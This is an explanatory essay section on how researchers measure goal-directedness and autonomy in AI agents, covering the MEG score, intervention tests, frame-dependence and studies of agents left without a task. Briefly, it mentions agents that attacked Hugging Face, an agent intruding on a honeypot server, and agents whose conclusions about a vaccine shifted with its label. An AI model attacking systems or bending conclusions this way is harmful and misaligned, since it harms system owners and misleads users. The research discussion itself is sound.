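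If Alice were a program, her code could answer the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. Someone reading the code would still have to trust that a variable called "Bob's behaviour" represents Bob's behaviour, and a neural network has no named variables. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could infer the agents' motive from their written reasoning, but most outside observers have no comparable evidence.

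### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An evaluator can ask an easier question, which is how much supposing a goal improves predictions of what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns this into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The calculation has three steps:

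1. The evaluator supposes a goal, written as a utility function *U* that gives each outcome a value.
2. For every attainable level of success, the evaluator finds the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it does.
3. The evaluator picks whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system did, and compares its predictions with random guessing.

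For a single choice between *n* options in situation *s*, the second step gives option *d* the probability

*π*_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* × E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(*β* × E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the expected utility of the option and the sum covers all the options *d*′. If *β* is 0, the choice is random. If *β* is large, the system nearly always takes the best option, and if *β* is negative, it favours the worst. The score is

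MEG = max over *β* of E[ log *π*_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ],

averaged over what the system actually did.

Suppose an agent has two options and takes the rewarded one 90% of the time. The best prediction also gives that option a probability of 90%. The score is then 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53 bits. An agent that always took the rewarded option would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

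An agent that took the rewarded option only 10% of the time would also score 0.53 bits, because assuming that it avoids the reward predicts its behaviour equally well. The researchers accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they mention that these agents could be given negative scores instead. The score measures how strongly the behaviour depends on an outcome. It doesn't show whether the system is trying to win or lose, so someone still has to make that assumption.

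The score also increases with the number of choices. Twenty independent choices like the one above would give 10.6 bits out of a possible 20. Evaluators should therefore compare two systems only on the same set of choices.

### Searching for an unknown goal

If the evaluator doesn't know the goal, the method searches a set of candidate goals and keeps the highest score. The candidates can be all the utility functions that a given neural network can represent. In that case, a program adjusts the candidate goal and *β* together, in small steps, until the predictions stop improving. It may stop before it reaches the best candidate, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score.

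The evaluator's choice of candidates can determine the result. Suppose a warehouse robot repeatedly chooses between two boxes and always takes the older one. If the evaluator considers only weight and distance, and neither is related to age, the robot scores 0 and appears to choose at random. Adding age to the candidates raises the score to 1 bit per choice.

Too wide a set of candidate goals is just as bad. If the set includes "to do exactly what it does", every fully predictable system gets the maximum score. This is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. The evaluator can exclude it by considering only goals about outcomes, such as which box leaves the warehouse, and not goals about the actions themselves. For the same reason, the researchers think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

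The method was tested on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured agents that behaved optimally. The scores use natural logarithms.

| Squares in the goal | Score with the true goal | Score from the search |
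|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The true goal's score mostly falls as the goal gets larger, because more kinds of behaviour would reach it and reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The search keeps finding high scores because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicts its path better than the true goal does. An outsider who trusted the search would get the agent's goal wrong. With a one-square goal, the search found a lower score than the true goal's. If the true goal was among the candidates, the search must have stopped too early.

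In the other experiment, the researchers made agents move at random part of the time. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 with the true goal and 26.1 from the search. With 90% random moves, both scores were close to 0. The trend is right, but 2.4 is very low for an agent that makes a good move at least nine times in ten, if the settings were otherwise the same as for the optimal agent, which scored 37.8. A likely reason is that random steps beside a cliff reduce the agent's level of success so much that the method predicts far more random behaviour than the agent shows. An agent that moved at random just as often on safe ground might score much higher.

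These are small tests in which the researchers knew every rule of the environment. The method needs this access because the evaluator has to run other behaviours in the environment to see what they would achieve. The researchers say they can't compute the score from observation alone. The score also applies only to the situations the system encountered, so two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the grid.

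### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were different.

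The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse goes the way it chose, and 25% of the time it slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%.

Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. This swaps the two chances, so a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left. If it does, its behaviour depends on what its choices lead to.

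A second change shows what the mouse wants for its own sake. The experimenter places the cheese so that the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets any. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm that identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

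The algorithm also relies on assumptions, since its proof of correctness requires every agent to choose the best available behaviour after each change. Without that requirement, the test could not rule out the reversed explanation, because a mouse that hated cheese and always chose badly would adapt in the same way. The test is stronger than passive observation because it rules out systems that are useful by accident, but it does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

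*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects that the algorithm requires the evaluator to label some variables as mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent with these labels but none in essentially the same model without them. It also gives only a yes or no, whereas MEG measures the degree of goal-directedness.

Whether a learned system counts as an agent under this definition depends on whether its training is included. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning systems the same way, because their behaviour no longer changes after training.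 A language-model agent is probably a less clear case, since it can often read the result of a failed command and try something else without retraining.

Such trials are rarely possible in deployment. The evaluator has to change what the system's actions do, ensure that the system can learn of the change, hold everything else constant, and watch enough decisions to see whether its behaviour has shifted. For example, an evaluator cannot make a stranger's self-driving car turn left when it steers right, and trying to do so would be dangerous.

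Someone who runs a honeypot has more control, because they own the server and can change what each command does. They could disable the route an intruding agent was using to reach a file and see whether it found another. If it did, that would be fairly good evidence of a goal. But if a person was supervising the agent, that person might have found the new route, and the goal could be theirs rather than the agent's.

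### Agency and the observer's frame of reference

Deciding which variables to include, and whether training is part of the system, may seem like a technical detail. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. By agency they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They take four conditions for it from earlier philosophical work and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

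- **A boundary.** The system must be separate from its surroundings, but there are often several reasonable places to draw the line. A stick might be part of the person who is using it or part of the environment.
- **A source of action.** The system must originate its own actions. Whether it seems to do so can depend on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
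- **A goal.** Even a broken thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. The observer needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It is fixed if the observer asks whether the rule itself ever changes.

All four conditions depend on such choices, so Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference, meaning the full set of these choices. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to future work.

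Their conclusion fits many of the measurements of autonomy. A robotaxi looks more independent if the boundary includes its remote assistants, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face looked more independent as a group than some did individually. The claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose the frame that predicts or explains the most. For autonomy, part of the frame also follows from the question being asked. If a regulator wants to know whether a human directed a machine, the human has to be outside the boundary, even if it might be natural to treat the two as one system. Speed is also relative to a frame, but police can enforce a speed limit because everyone agrees to measure speed relative to the road.

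### Agents without a task

If an assigned goal can hide an agent's own tendencies, assigning no goal might reveal them. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents on six models, three times each. Their prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each of the 18 runs lasted ten cycles, and what the agent wrote at the end of one cycle became a private note to itself for the next. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, who replied briefly, but could take no other outside actions.

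Szeider found three patterns. Some agents gave themselves projects. One running on o3 designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote code it could not run, and looked for bugs by reasoning through it. Others experimented on themselves. One running on Gemini predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. The rest wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
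|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Even 18 runs are decent evidence that the models differ. If the patterns had nothing to do with the model, the chance that three or more models would each show a single pattern in all three of their runs would be only about 1%. However, Szeider identified the patterns in these same runs, so new runs would be a better test, ideally sorted by people who don't know which model produced each one.

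Three runs per model are too few to show how consistent any one model is. Szeider describes some models as settling on a pattern deterministically, but a model that chose a pattern only 37% of the time would still choose it three times in a row in 5% of cases. Szeider also set the models to produce output with little randomness, which may have made the runs more alike. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session, but with 18 runs the true rate of such behaviour could be as high as 15%.

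The agents may have had a goal. The prompt said they were designed for "continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. The operator told one Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. An Opus agent changed direction after the operator challenged its reasoning. The three models that sent the most messages produced no projects in nine runs, while the other three produced seven. Talking to a person may have encouraged the agents to write about themselves, or agents that were already doing so may have had more to ask. Szeider could distinguish between these explanations by running the same models without an operator.

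Szeider attributes the patterns to training, not self-awareness. An agent that chooses to study ants exercises more autonomy over its subject than a chess program does, because no human picked the subject. But ten cycles of work on ants don't show that the agent has a lasting goal, because it may only have been continuing from its own notes. A simple version of the test by change would be to delete the notes halfway through and see whether the agent returned to ants.

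The six models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. More recent work has examined agents that are given a task but have some freedom in how to do it, which is closer to ordinary use. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed medical data containing a harmful effect, with the exposure labelled as a vaccine, as alcohol or simply as X. When the instructions left the method open, agents running on GLM-5.2 concluded that the vaccine was harmful in 12% of runs. This rose to 28% when the instructions said which effect to estimate, and to 46% when they also explained which measurements came after the exposure. The evidence was the same throughout, and the results for the vaccine moved closer to those for alcohol and X as the instructions became more specific. The label therefore seems to have affected the agents' conclusions more when the instructions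 were looser, although nobody had asked them to treat vaccines differently.
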